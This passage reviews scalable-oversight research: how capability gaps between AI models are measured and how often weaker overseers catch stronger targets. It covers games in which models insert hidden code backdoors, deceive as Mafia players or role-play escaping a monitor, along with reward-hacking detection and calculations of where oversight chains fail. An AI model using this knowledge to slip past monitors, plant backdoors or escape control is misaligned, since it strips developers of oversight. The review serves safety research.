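The step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview is a good test of these conversions, because several groups measured it or tried to predict it within a few months:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's internal version of the ECI | from about 153 to about 161 |
| Epoch AI's index of cyber benchmarks | Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of trend |
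| Cooling Tower, a simulated network attack | Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, all other models in none |
| METR's 50% time horizon | from about 12 hours to at least 16 hours |

*Over eight months of progress in two* reads the two index scores off Anthropic's chart and notes that the gain of about 8 points took two months, while a gain of that size previously took about half a year.

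Naam thinks the jump was less impressive. According to the same article, he used a Claude Opus model to convert Anthropic's scores to the public ECI scale, and Mythos Preview came out closer to the existing trend. The article's author didn't check the analysis but suspects it contains mistakes, because Naam's value for Claude 3 Opus doesn't match the public one. Naam's underlying concern is reasonable, since Anthropic's index includes internal benchmarks that the company may have optimised for. But rescaling alone would not remove the jump, because Anthropic measured its older models on the same index.

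In cybersecurity, the evidence for a large step is stronger, though Epoch AI's estimate of 7 months has a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead of trend. Some sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 did as well as Mythos Preview on many cyber tests. Epoch AI found that this was because many of those tests were nearly saturated and some of the results came from an early version of Mythos Preview, which was considerably weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners in April.

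The index mostly covers building attacks, so whether Mythos Preview was also much better at finding flaws is less clear. Serious vulnerabilities recorded across 21 organisations in May 2026 were 262% above the 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits to pay for the search, and earlier models might have found many of them with the same budget. In curl, which is heavily audited, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and reported four others that weren't real. The model may have been near the trend at finding flaws, which is the skill closest to looking for a planted backdoor.

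The UK AI Security Institute tested models on Cooling Tower, a cyber range (a simulated network) in which an agent has to find and carry out a whole chain of attacks. Going from no successes to 3 in 10 may not mean a new ability, because a model that succeeds 10% of the time still fails ten times in a row in about 35% of cases. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the step could be small or very large.

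The time horizon is even less informative, partly because METR can't measure reliably above 16 hours. METR also tested the early version of Mythos Preview, so its result and Epoch AI's 7-month figure are for different models. If horizons had kept doubling every 89 days, a model released two months after Opus 4.6 would have had a horizon of about 19 hours, which is well inside METR's wide interval for Mythos Preview.

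Others tried to fill the gap by converting index scores into hours:

| Source | Predicted 50% horizon | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Donahue | 16 hours | Capability scores of 14 reasoning models |
| *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* | 40 hours | Anthropic's index |
| *Over eight months of progress in two* | 87 hours | Months of progress, at one doubling every 3 months |

*How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) fits a line with an R² of 0.977, and *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* fits one with an R² above 0.99, but their predictions differ by 1.3 doublings. Both extend their lines beyond the models used to fit them, and a high R² is little evidence that such extrapolation is accurate.

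The 87-hour horizon depends on how many months of progress the jump represents. The article uses 8.6 months, based on Anthropic's highest estimate of the acceleration. Its other estimate, which converts a jump of about 8 points at the old rate of progress, gives about 6 months and a horizon of 49 hours. The author is unsure how much to trust any of these numbers.

METR's result of "at least 16 hours" is a lower bound, so it is consistent with 40 hours as well as with Donahue's 16. The 80% horizon would be a better test, because the prediction from Anthropic's index is 5.5 hours, and METR's tasks can still distinguish between models at that length.

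## How oversight success depends on a rating gap

Researchers can learn how often an overseer succeeds only by setting overseers against targets and counting the wins. Converting between units cannot show whether Claude Opus 4.6 would have caught Mythos Preview misbehaving. Engels and colleagues ran such contests in early 2025 with 14 language models and four games, then calculated how often a chain of these checks would succeed.

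### Two ratings for each model

Each game has an overseer role and a target role. Engels and colleagues paired the models in both roles, recorded how often the overseer won, and fitted two Elo ratings to each model, one per role.

Within a game, overseer and target ratings share one scale, because overseers play against targets. A model rated 100 points higher as an overseer than as a target should therefore win 64% of its games as overseer against a copy of itself.

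Engels and colleagues plotted both ratings against each model's general ability, measured by its score on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. These scores run from 1103 for a small Llama model to 1377 for a version of ChatGPT-4o. The general gap between an overseer and its target is the difference between their leaderboard scores, while the game gap is the target's rating as a target minus the overseer's rating as an overseer. The expected success rate depends only on the game gap, so the game gap, in Elo points, is the oversight-relevant gap for that game.

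### A curve with two plateaus

Engels and colleagues expect a model's rating in a game to depend on its general rating g in three stages:

- below g₁: game rating = R₁
- from g₁ to g₂: game rating = R₁ + m(g − g₁)
- above g₂: game rating = R₂

A model below g₁ can't play the game at all, so a slightly better model loses just as often. For example, a toddler who can't make legal chess moves won't win more games by learning to count. A model above g₂ already plays the game as well as possible, so further capability gains don't improve its results. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, even if one is smarter than the other.

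In between, the slope m is the number of game points a model gains for each general point. With a slope of 0.5, a model that gains 100 points on the leaderboard gains 50 in the game. With a slope of 2 it gains 200, and with a slope of zero it gains none.

Engels and colleagues tested whether real models follow this curve by having them write programs that play a counting game. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by adding 1 and then bringing the total to 6, 11, 16 and 21. The weakest models' programs played badly, stronger models' programs played steadily better, and the curve flattened once models had found the winning strategy. Some of the weaker models were well off the curve, possibly because of problems with the leaderboard.

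Few games will show all three stages when the models are so similar in strength. Engels and colleagues therefore used a statistical test that penalises extra parameters to decide, for each game, whether the data justified fitting either plateau or only a straight line.

### The four games

In Mafia, five villagers are the overseers and one Mafia player is the target. The villagers don't know who the Mafia player is. Each night the Mafia player eliminates someone, and each day the surviving players talk and vote one player out. The villagers win if they vote out the Mafia player, and the Mafia player wins if it survives until only one villager is left. The overseers' and target's ratings both rise with general ability, but the overseers' rating rises faster, so general ability helps more with detecting deception than with deceiving. Engels and colleagues tested only this mix of players, and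 the results might differ with two Mafia players.

In Debate, two targets argue for opposite answers to a question, and an overseer judges which answer is right. On three of the four question sets, the judge's rating rose with general ability while the debaters' stayed level, presumably because the debater arguing for the truth improves along with its opponent. On the fourth, BoolQ, both ratings were mostly flat. Each set contributed only 20 questions. The setup also wouldn't work if both debaters cooperated to mislead the judge.

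In Backdoor Code, the target adds a hidden fault to a short program from a programming contest. It wins if the program still passes its ordinary tests, gives a wrong answer on an input the target chose, and gets past the overseer. The overseer judges each program five times, and the majority verdict counts. The overseers start with a large advantage, and even the strongest targets don't do significantly better than 50% against the weakest overseers. But the target's rating rises steeply with general ability, while the overseer's hardly rises.

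The steep slope that makes this result look like the most worrying of the four comes from programming skill. Stronger models more often produced a working backdoor, but their working backdoors were no more likely to get past the overseer than those of weaker models. Since a model can't produce working backdoors more than 100% of the time, the target's line should eventually flatten, unless still stronger models also become better at deception.

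Wargames is a role-playing game about a fictional AI company. The target plays an AI that tries to escape, the overseer plays the system that monitors it, and a third model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrates. In each of five rounds, both players submit five actions and the narrator decides what happens. At the end, the narrator decides whether the AI escaped. Engels and colleagues ran 50 games for each pair of models. The overseer's rating rises with general ability. The target's rating is mostly flat according to the paper, but their online summary describes it as rising slowly, with a less clean fit.

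The narrator may be part of the reason. Models of all strengths used much the same strategies, and the narrator reused story elements. In 12% of the transcripts, the AI tries to manipulate Dr Anya Sharma, a scientist character from a chatbot website. A stronger target may have had better plans that didn't affect how the narrator told the story. Engels and colleagues instructed the narrator to be stricter, but the results hardly changed.

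| Game | Overseer's rating | Target's rating | Success at a general gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | rises | flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | rises faster | rises | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | nearly flat | rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | rises | mostly flat | 9.4% |

The percentages are for a chain with the best number of checks, so a single check across the whole gap can't do better and may do worse. Debate's result is also less good than it looks, because a judge who flips a coin is right half the time, while a player who acts at random in the other three games almost never wins.

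### One general gap, several game gaps

In a single check, a success rate of 51.7% corresponds to an overseer 12 Elo points ahead of its target. The other three rates correspond to overseers 323, 382 and 394 points behind. So a developer who knows only that a target is 400 points ahead on the leaderboard can't tell whether the overseer is, in practice, about level with the target or nearly 400 points behind. That depends on what the target is trying to do and how the overseer checks it.

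The game gap comes from two quantities besides the general gap. One is the target's slope. The other is the overseer's head start, meaning the number of game points by which a model in the overseer's role outrates an equally able model in the target's role. On the sloping part of the curves,

game gap = (target's slope × general gap) − head start

Here are three invented games, each with a general gap of 100 points:

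| Game | Head start | Target's slope | Game gap | Overseer's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 200 | 0.2 | −180 | 74% |
| Y | 200 | 1.5 | −50 | 57% |
| Z | 0 | 1.5 | 150 | 30% |

Y and Z could be the same game at different levels of ability. Suppose the overseer's slope in Y is 1. For every 100 general points that both sides gain, the overseer gains 100 game points and the target gains 150, so the head start shrinks by 50. After 400 general points the head start is gone, and the same 100-point gap that gave a 57% success rate now gives 30%. A developer who measured a safe gap early in the chain and kept to it would see oversight success fall by almost half.

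For this reason, Engels and colleagues recommend designing oversight so that the overseer has a large head start and a steep slope, and the target has a shallow slope. Backdoor Code meets the first condition but not the other two.

### Splitting the gap into steps

Suppose a developer uses a bootstrapping chain, which Engels and colleagues call Nested Scalable Oversight, to cover a general gap D between the first overseer and the final target in n equal steps. The first overseer has a game rating of zero and a head start of h.

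By the k-th check, the overseer is k − 1 steps above the first one, and the target is k steps above it. Multiplying by their slopes gives their ratings in the game:

overseer's rating = (overseer's slope) × (k − 1) × D/n

target's rating = (target's slope) × k × D/n − h

The difference is the game gap for that check, and the Elo formula turns it into a chance of success. Multiplying the n chances gives the chance that the whole chain succeeds.

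If both slopes are 1, k cancels and every check has the same game gap, D/n − h. The chain's chance of success is then

P(n) = [1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − h)/400))]ⁿ

For example, if the first overseer and the final target are separated by a general gap of 500 and a game gap of 300, the head start is 500 − 300 = 200 points.

| Number of checks | General gap per check | Game gap per check | Success of each check | Success of the chain |
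|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 300 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 250 | 50 | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | 167 | −33 | 55% | 16% |
| 4 | 125 | −75 | 61% | 14% |
| 5 | 100 | −100 | 64% | 11% |
| 10 | 50 | −150 | 70% | 3% |

Splitting the gap once nearly triples each check's chance of success, which is just enough to make up for needing two checks. After that, each split helps less. Even if the next model were no stronger than its overseer, the overseer would succeed only 76% of the time, because its only advantage would be its 200-point head start. Each extra check therefore multiplies the chain's chance of success by at most 0.76, however small the step.

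The larger the head start, the smaller this cost. When failures are rare, the chain's chance of failure is roughly the sum of the chances for its checks:

n × 10^((D/n − h)/400)

More checks increase the first factor and reduce the second, and the sum is smallest when each step is about 174 general points. For a general gap of 1,500 points, Engels and colleagues get 8.6 steps from this rule, which in practice means nine. With a smaller head start, each check is riskier, so it is better to use fewer checks and longer steps. At a head start of 200 points, the best step is about 260 points.

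In this calculation, the head start matters far more than the number of checks. The following table applies the same formula to a general gap of 1,000 points:

| Head start | Success with one check | Best number of checks | Success with that number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | 1 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 3 | 0.9% |
| 200 | 1.0% | 4 | 3.4% |
| 400 | 3.1% | 5 | 25% |
| 800 | 24% | 6 | 86% |

The head start also explains the paper's strange result that a larger general gap makes a chain more likely to succeed if the game gap stays the same. If the general gap grows but the game gap doesn't, targets of the overseer's own strength must be weaker at the game than before, so the first checks are easier. The result doesn't mean that cleverer targets are easier to oversee.

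When the slopes differ, the checks are no longer equally hard. In one of Engels and colleagues' examples, the overseer's slope is 1, the target's slope is 2, and both the general gap and the game gap are 2,000. Eleven checks are best, and the chain succeeds about 8% of the time, compared with 0.001% for a single check. The first check is almost certain to succeed, but the last has only a 26% chance because the head start has nearly disappeared by then. Unequal steps might do better, but the paper considers only equal ones.

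### When a single check is best

If the overseer has no head start, splitting the gap makes things worse. Suppose a chain has two equal checks, and the odds against the overseer are q to 1 in each. Since Elo gaps add up and odds multiply, a single check across the whole gap has odds of q² to 1 against it. The two options succeed with probability

one check: 1 / (1 + q²)

two checks: 1 / (1 + q)² = 1 / (1 + 2q + q²)

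The extra 2q comes from the cases where exactly one of the two checks fails. With a general gap of 500, a single check succeeds 5.3% of the time and two checks succeed 3.7% of the time. If the target has the advantage at equal ability, each check adds the overseer's disadvantage again, so one check is still best.

In Backdoor Code, two checks are best at a moderate general gap, where the overseers still have an advantage. At larger gaps, the target's rating, which rises faster, overtakes the overseer's, and a single check is best again. In the other three games, where the overseer's rating rises faster, the best number of checks keeps growing with the gap.

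A chain is also pointless if the overseer has reached its upper plateau, because its successors would be no better at checking. A chain doesn't help when the target's line is flat either, because the final target is then no harder to catch than a weaker one, and the checks in between only add chances to fail. Debate and Wargames come close to this case, so even the best chain there can't do much better than the first overseer alone.

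Finally, the gap may be too small for splitting it into two checks to help. With both slopes at 1, two checks can beat one only if the general gap is more than about 240 points, however large the head start. The 14 models in the experiments span 274 points. Arena's top 40 in November 2026 span only 51, so unless the slopes are nearly 5, the fortieth model should check the first directly by this calculation.

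This result contradicts the usual advice to keep steps small, and it follows from treating each check as independent. If each generation repairs some of the errors it inherits, as Clymer argues, then multiplying the separate probabilities is the wrong way to calculate a chain's chance of success.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

The success rates at a 400-point gap are all extrapolations, since no two of the models were more than 274 points apart. Engels and colleagues extended the straight lines and assumed that neither role reaches its upper plateau, although plateaus are central to their account of how ability turns into skill. In their online summary, they go further and say that success falls to nearly zero at a general gap of around 1,000 points. The real rates would be lower than these estimates if overseers reach their plateau first, and higher if targets do.

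The slopes also depend on the leaderboard. If its easy prompts make two models look half as far apart as they are, the slope per leaderboard point is twice as steep. This matters little when predicting results for models in the same data. But Arena has since changed its prompts and fitting method, so a slope from early 2025 may not apply to its current scores.

All the models are from early 2025 or before, and they tried to deceive only because Engels and colleagues told them to. A model with its own goal of deceiving might be more persistent, or might have practiced during training. A prompt can also fail to produce a real attempt. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, refused to play Wargames so often that Engels and colleagues left it out. They would have preferred to fine-tune the models to behave as adversaries, but the companies that own many of them don't allow it.

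The assumption that the checks are independent could matter most for a real chain. In the two-check example, each check succeeds 43% of the time, and multiplying gives an 18% chance that both succeed. If both overseers have the same blind spots, so that the checks always succeed or fail together, both succeed 43% of the time. If the second check fails whenever the first succeeds, perhaps because the models that are easiest to catch become the worst overseers, they never both succeed. Knowing each check's success rate isn't enough to tell which case applies. Engels and colleagues tested only single checks, so they have no data on whether one check's result depends on another's.

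The calculation also assumes that a target becomes a trustworthy overseer once its own overseer has won. In Backdoor Code, winning can mean catching the target inserting a backdoor. The developer would then have to retrain or replace the target before the next oversight step, and the replacement might have a different rating.

Even so, the framework is useful for working out what a safe chain would require. Engels and colleagues compare oversight with nuclear reactors, for which the US standard is less than one case of core damage in 10,000 years of operation. To fail only once in 10,000 attempts, an overseer would need to be 1,600 points ahead of its target in the game, and none of the four estimates is close to that.

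A company that keeps releasing models also has to succeed repeatedly. If each chain fails with probability f, and failure is permanent, the number of chains after which the chance of still being in control drops to one half is

ln(1/2) / ln(1 − f)

For the best chain in the table of head starts, with an 86% chance of success, that is between four and five chains.

### Later evidence

Two papers from 2026 cite the framework but run different experiments, and neither tests whether the slopes from 2025 hold for newer models. *Thinking Out Loud*, which is about detecting deception in negotiations between unequal models, uses the framework to argue that the size of a mismatch affects how likely oversight is to fail. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* proposes a method with formal guarantees for supervising AI agents, which it describes as complementary to studying how success changes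 with the gap.

Other experiments give evidence about the slopes without using Elo ratings. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) had three sizes of Qwen2.5 read the reasoning of models that had learned to exploit loopholes in mathematics problems. Larger overseers detected the cheating better, but the version with 72 billion parameters was not much better than the one with 14 billion. This would fit an overseer approaching its upper plateau, though three sizes are too few to establish one. Stronger targets were harder to catch because their reasoning was better written. In Backdoor Code, by contrast, the stronger models' working backdoors were no harder to detect, so the target's slope seems to depend on both the model and the kind of deception.

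*The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine models on a detection task and found no sign that more capable models were better overseers. The models fell 30 to 49 percentage points short of the best possible score, although the task was easy enough that a 20-line program achieves that score. With only nine models, the study could detect only a strong relation between capability and oversight, so a weaker one could still exist. Giving seven of the models a procedure to follow raised their average accuracy from 58.9% to 83.8%. In log-odds, that is a gain of about 220 Elo points as overseers, with no change in their general ability.

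## Oversight experiments that measure the gap in other ways

Engels and colleagues placed overseers and targets on a leaderboard scale. Other researchers have created the gap by pairing models of different sizes, or by giving the target information or tools that the overseer lacks. They also define success differently, so nobody can plot all their results on one curve.

### Weak-to-strong training

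In weak-to-strong training, the overseer is a weak model that labels examples, making some mistakes, and a stronger model learns from those labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with models from the GPT-4 family in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They measured the gap between weak and strong models by pre-training compute. Their models spanned 7 orders of magnitude (OOMs), or about three and a half steps between early GPT generations.

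The strong model might simply copy the weak one's mistakes. Burns and colleagues hoped that it would already know how to do the task from pre-training, so that the labels would only need to show it which task to do. For each pair of models, they compared three test scores:

1. the weak model's score after training on correct answers (weak performance)
2. the strong model's score after training on the weak model's labels (weak-to-strong performance)
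3. the strong model's score after training on correct answers (the ceiling).

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance from the first score to the third that the second one covers:

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

If the weak model scores 60%, the strong model scores 70% after learning from it, and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 10/20, or 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the strong model did no better than the weak model, and a PGR of 1 means it reached the ceiling despite the weak model's mistakes.

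The same PGR can correspond to very different shortfalls. If the ceiling is 96% instead of 80%, a PGR of one half means a score of 78%, which is 18 points below what the strong model could do instead of 10. PGR also depends on the scale used to measure performance. In log-odds, the strong model recovers 45% of the gap when the ceiling is 80% and 31% when it is 96%.

Burns and colleagues used three kinds of task. The first was a set of 22 language tests with two possible answers per question. The second was chess puzzles, in which a model had to find the best first move. The third was reward modelling, in which a model predicts which of two chatbot answers people will prefer.

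| Task | PGR as the strong model grows | Typical PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Language tests | rises | over 20% even across very large gaps, often over 50% for the largest strong models |
| Chess puzzles | falls | can exceed 40% for small gaps, near zero with the smallest weak models |
| Reward modelling | roughly level | about 10%, almost never over 20% |

On the language tests, the PGR rose when Burns and colleagues used a larger strong model, which widens the gap in compute, and also when they used a larger weak model, which narrows it. So even within one kind of task, the number of OOMs between two models isn't enough to predict the PGR.

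They also tested bootstrapping, in which each model teaches the next larger one. On the chess puzzles, they put two models of intermediate size between the weakest and the strongest, which raised the PGR, especially for the largest models. In early trials, bootstrapping helped only a little on the language tests and not at all in reward modelling. One would expect this if splitting a gap helps only where success falls as the gap grows, a pattern that also appears in Engels and colleagues' calculations.

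Changing the training method had a larger effect than using intermediate models. Burns and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewards the strong model for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradict the weak labels. On the language tests, this raised the median PGR across the widest gap from about 25% to nearly 80%, but it made results slightly worse for smaller strong models. A limit on step size would therefore have to specify the training method.

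These results may be too optimistic about future models. Burns and colleagues point out that their strong models were trained on a lot of human writing about similar tasks, whereas a superhuman model's knowledge may not appear in any text. Future models will probably also be very good at predicting what people would say, which makes it easier for them to learn their teachers' mistakes. The PGR measures only how much ability the weak labels bring out, not whether the overseer would notice if the target were hiding something.

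Later researchers used the same procedure and found that the gap matters in other settings too. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) used an image-recognition test on which the strong model's ceiling was 74%. It varied the weak model's training time and measured the gap in accuracy instead of compute. The PGR was high when the weak model's accuracy was close to the ceiling, and it fell steadily as the gap widened.

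*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the strong model beats its teacher by at least the amount by which the two disagree. A strong model that learns to agree with its teacher about everything gains nothing. The proof also shows that the main limits are the quality of the weak model and the training objective.

### Judging debaters who know more

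In the debate experiments, the overseer acts as a judge and does no training, as in Engels and colleagues' Debate game. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) created the gap by withholding information from the judge. Two debaters could read a science-fiction story of about 7,000 tokens and argued for opposite answers to a question about it. The judge saw only their arguments and quotations, and a program marked each quotation that it found in the story.

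One experiment compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single model that argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. GPT-4-Turbo served as both the judge and the experts, so the gap in general capability was close to zero, although the experts had some extra help because the most persuasive of 16 drafts was selected.

| Judge | Answering alone | Consultancy | Debate | With the story |
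|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 93% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | probably at least 89% |

Khan and colleagues also use the PGR here, measuring the gap from the judge's score alone to its score with the story. For the model judge, debate recovers 28 of 45 points, or 62%, and consultancy recovers 13%. For human judges, debate recovers 70% if the true ceiling is 100%, and 97% if it is 89%.

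They then varied the debaters' skill and kept the same judge. They made 20 debaters from four models by selecting or revising drafts to different degrees, and gave each debater an Elo rating for persuasiveness. The judge became more accurate as the debaters' ratings rose, because skill helped the debater with the correct answer more than its opponent. In consultancy, the judge became less accurate as the consultant became more persuasive. So a wider gap, measured in persuasive skill, improved oversight in debate but worsened it in consultancy.

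Ordinary use of AI is more like consultancy, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), because a person usually has to decide whether to accept one model's answer with no opponent to challenge it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) gives some reason to worry about that. When a language model tried to persuade people who weren't confident of their own answer, it was as successful with falsehoods as with truths. Arguing for the truth helped models less than it helped human persuaders, and the paper suggests that this advantage may shrink further as models become more persuasive.

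A gap in information may also be unusually easy to bridge, since a single verified quotation can supply a missing fact but not a missing ability to reason. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, therefore varied the strength of the judge. Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters, and four models served as judge on nine tasks with 128 questions each. Kenton and colleagues don't state the gap in any unit, but they give a rough order of the judges, with Gemma 7B weakest, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 about level, and Gemini Pro 1.5 strongest.

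Debate beat consultancy on every task. Whether it beat leaving the judge to answer alone depended on the judge. These are the results for the five text tasks, including mathematics and logic, on which judge and debaters had the same information:

| Judge | Accuracy with debate, compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | lower |
| GPT-3.5 | higher (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | no significant difference (p = 0.1) |
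| Gemini Pro 1.5 | lower |

Kenton and colleagues think Gemma 7B was too weak to gain much from the arguments, which would put it on the lower plateau of Engels and colleagues' curve. Gemini Pro 1.5 was as strong as the debaters, so it had little to gain from them. The other two judges were in the range where debate was supposed to help, but the benefit for them was small or absent.

Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which Gemini Pro 1.5, the best judge, chose the wrong answer. In 11 of them, the judge had the information it needed but made a logical error. Often the honest debater had already pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument.

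Kenton and colleagues also rated five debaters, and stronger debaters again made the judge more accurate, but only slightly. The ratings in the two studies look alike but are on different scales. Kenton and colleagues divide rating differences by 500 instead of the usual 400, so a 400-point lead in their study means odds of 6.3 to 1 rather than 10 to 1.

### Scoring the method instead of the judge

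Accuracy can be a misleading measure of oversight. In another test by Kenton and colleagues, the consultant chose which answer to defend, and on the five tasks above it chose correctly 84% of the time. Judges were about as likely to accept its wrong answers as its right ones. A judge who accepted every answer would have scored 84% without catching any errors. Debate made judges much better at noticing when the stronger model had chosen wrongly, but somewhat less accurate when it had chosen correctly.

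Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose a score that avoids this problem. They run the oversight method twice on each question, once with a model that argues for the true answer and once with a model that argues for the false one. The agent score difference is

ln(judge's belief in the true answer) − ln(judge's belief in the false answer)

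where each belief comes from the run in which the model argued for that answer. If the judge believes the truthful model with probability 0.8 and the lying model with probability 0.6, the score is 0.29. A judge who believes everyone completely gets ln 1 − ln 1 = 0, however often the models happen to tell the truth.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues ran their trial on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The targets were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one. The gap therefore reflected differences in both models and tools, and the researchers did not quantify it. For the results, they replaced the logarithms with another scoring rule, which by their formula equals twice the difference between the two probabilities.

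| Method | Score | Difference in the judge's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 | 0.68 to 0.71 |
| Judge answers alone | 1.24 | 0.62 |
| Judge reads one argument | 1.23 | 0.61 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 | 0.14 to 0.18 |

Debate scored highest, but the judge working alone already achieved most of that score. Consultancy did far worse than having the judge read a single argument, although the main difference is that in consultancy the judge can ask questions. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues infer that the conversation gives the model more chances to manipulate the judge. The trial used only one judge and five targets, so it is more a demonstration of the method than a test of it.

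The score is also an average over questions. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at the worst cases as well, because a single piece of vulnerable code that gets past the overseer could let an AI escape.

### Errors that overseer and target share

Suppose a target answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong, while its weaker overseer would get 200 wrong. The overseer notices a possible error whenever its own answer differs. How many of the 100 errors it notices depends on how much the two sets of mistakes overlap:

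| | Mistakes unrelated | All the target's mistakes shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 720 | 800 |
| Only the overseer wrong | 180 | 100 |
| Only the target wrong | 80 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 100 |

In the first case, the overseer disagrees with 80 of the target's 100 errors. In the second, it disagrees with none of them, so all its objections are false alarms. The overseer's accuracy is 80% and the target's is 90% in both cases, so a unit based on scores gives the same gap.

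Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure this overlap. They start from an existing measure:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement here means both models are right or both are wrong. In the example, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The first pair agrees 74% of the time, so its similarity is 0. The second pair agrees 90% of the time, so its similarity is 0.62. Goel and colleagues' own version, called CAPA, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

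Goel and colleagues had nine models judge 39 models' written answers to 8,707 hard questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. This is partly because better models resemble good judges more, but the link remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, which had known answers, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

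The judge overrated the weaker model more than the stronger one, even though the judge presumably had a larger capability lead over the weaker model. A developer who compared only capability scores would have expected the weaker model, the small Qwen model, to be easier to oversee.

Similarity between models also affects weak-to-strong training. Across 12 pairs of models, the strong model gained more from the weak one's labels on tasks where the two differed more. Goel and colleagues attribute the larger gains to knowledge that the weak model has and the strong model lacks.

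Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. If that continues, a step of the same size will be harder to oversee later in a chain than at the start.

Small steps may make the problem worse. Burns and colleagues found that strong models copied more of the weak model's mistakes when they were closer to it in size. Neighbouring models in a chain could share many blind spots, particularly if one company trains them on similar data. Neither study tested a chain for this, but shared blind spots would be a reason to choose an overseer from another model family, even one further behind the target.

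Overall capability may also be a poor guide to how good an overseer is, as the small study in *The Oversight Gap* suggested.

### Measuring oversight directly

A developer who wants to know whether a particular overseer can handle a particular target could measure the overseer's accuracy directly, without units for the capability gap. The experimenters pick tasks whose answers they know, withhold the answers from the overseer, and record how often it reaches the right verdict. That accuracy already reflects the effects of shared errors, missing tools and anything else that affects the outcome.

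In sandwiching, an early design of this kind, non-experts try to match experts' performance on a task by working with a model that is better at it than they are but worse than the experts. According to Kenton and colleagues, Cotra proposed the design in 2021 and Bowman and colleagues formalised it in 2022. Kenton and colleagues use a cheaper version, with known answers in place of the experts and weaker models in place of the non-experts.

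Showing directly that failures are rare takes many trials. If an overseer has no failures in n independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 128 trials without a failure, the rate could be as high as 2.3%. To show that it is below one in 10,000, the figure Engels and colleagues take from nuclear safety, a developer would need about 30,000 trials in a row without a failure.

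The method also requires known answers, but bootstrapping is meant for work that nobody can judge. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that there will be no correct labels for tasks that only superhuman models can solve. A developer could measure every overseer early in a chain but none later, where mistakes do the most harm.

Experimenters can get round this by planting the faults, as in the backdoor trials described earlier, but a planted fault has to resemble what a hostile target would do. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues note that their experiments depend on current models simulating bad behaviour reasonably well when told to. A misaligned target that knows about the trial could plant obvious faults and keep the subtle ones for later.

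Another reply is to study the problem at a lower level, where people know the answers, and extrapolate. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues do this by plotting their score against the targets' persuasive ability. In debate, the score rises with ability, which suggests that debate would keep working with stronger models, but they say this doesn't guarantee that it would work with superhuman ones. They add that a method might do well only in subjects where correct answers are available.

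Some measures, such as the win rates and persuasiveness ratings used by Khan and colleagues, can be calculated without knowing the correct answers. But higher persuasiveness ratings went with higher accuracy in debate and lower accuracy in consultancy, so a developer would first need to use questions with known answers to learn whether a higher rating indicates higher or lower accuracy. Burns and colleagues suggest checking whether a strong model's answers are consistent with one another. This would expose some errors but miss those that are consistent with the model's other answers.

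Together, these replies extend direct measurement somewhat beyond the point where people can grade the work themselves. Beyond that extended range, a developer still has to extrapolate from the size of the gap.

None of these experiments tests which unit best predicts whether oversight succeeds. To measure the gap, Burns and colleagues used compute, Khan and colleagues used access to a text and ratings for persuasiveness, and Kenton and colleagues used a rough ranking of judges. Goel and colleagues come closest to comparing measures, because they predict a judge's marks from both the target's accuracy and its similarity to the judge, and find that each contributes. A fuller test would take one set of overseers and targets, measure every pair in effective compute, ECI points, time horizons and shared errors, and check which of these best predicts how often the overseer succeeds.
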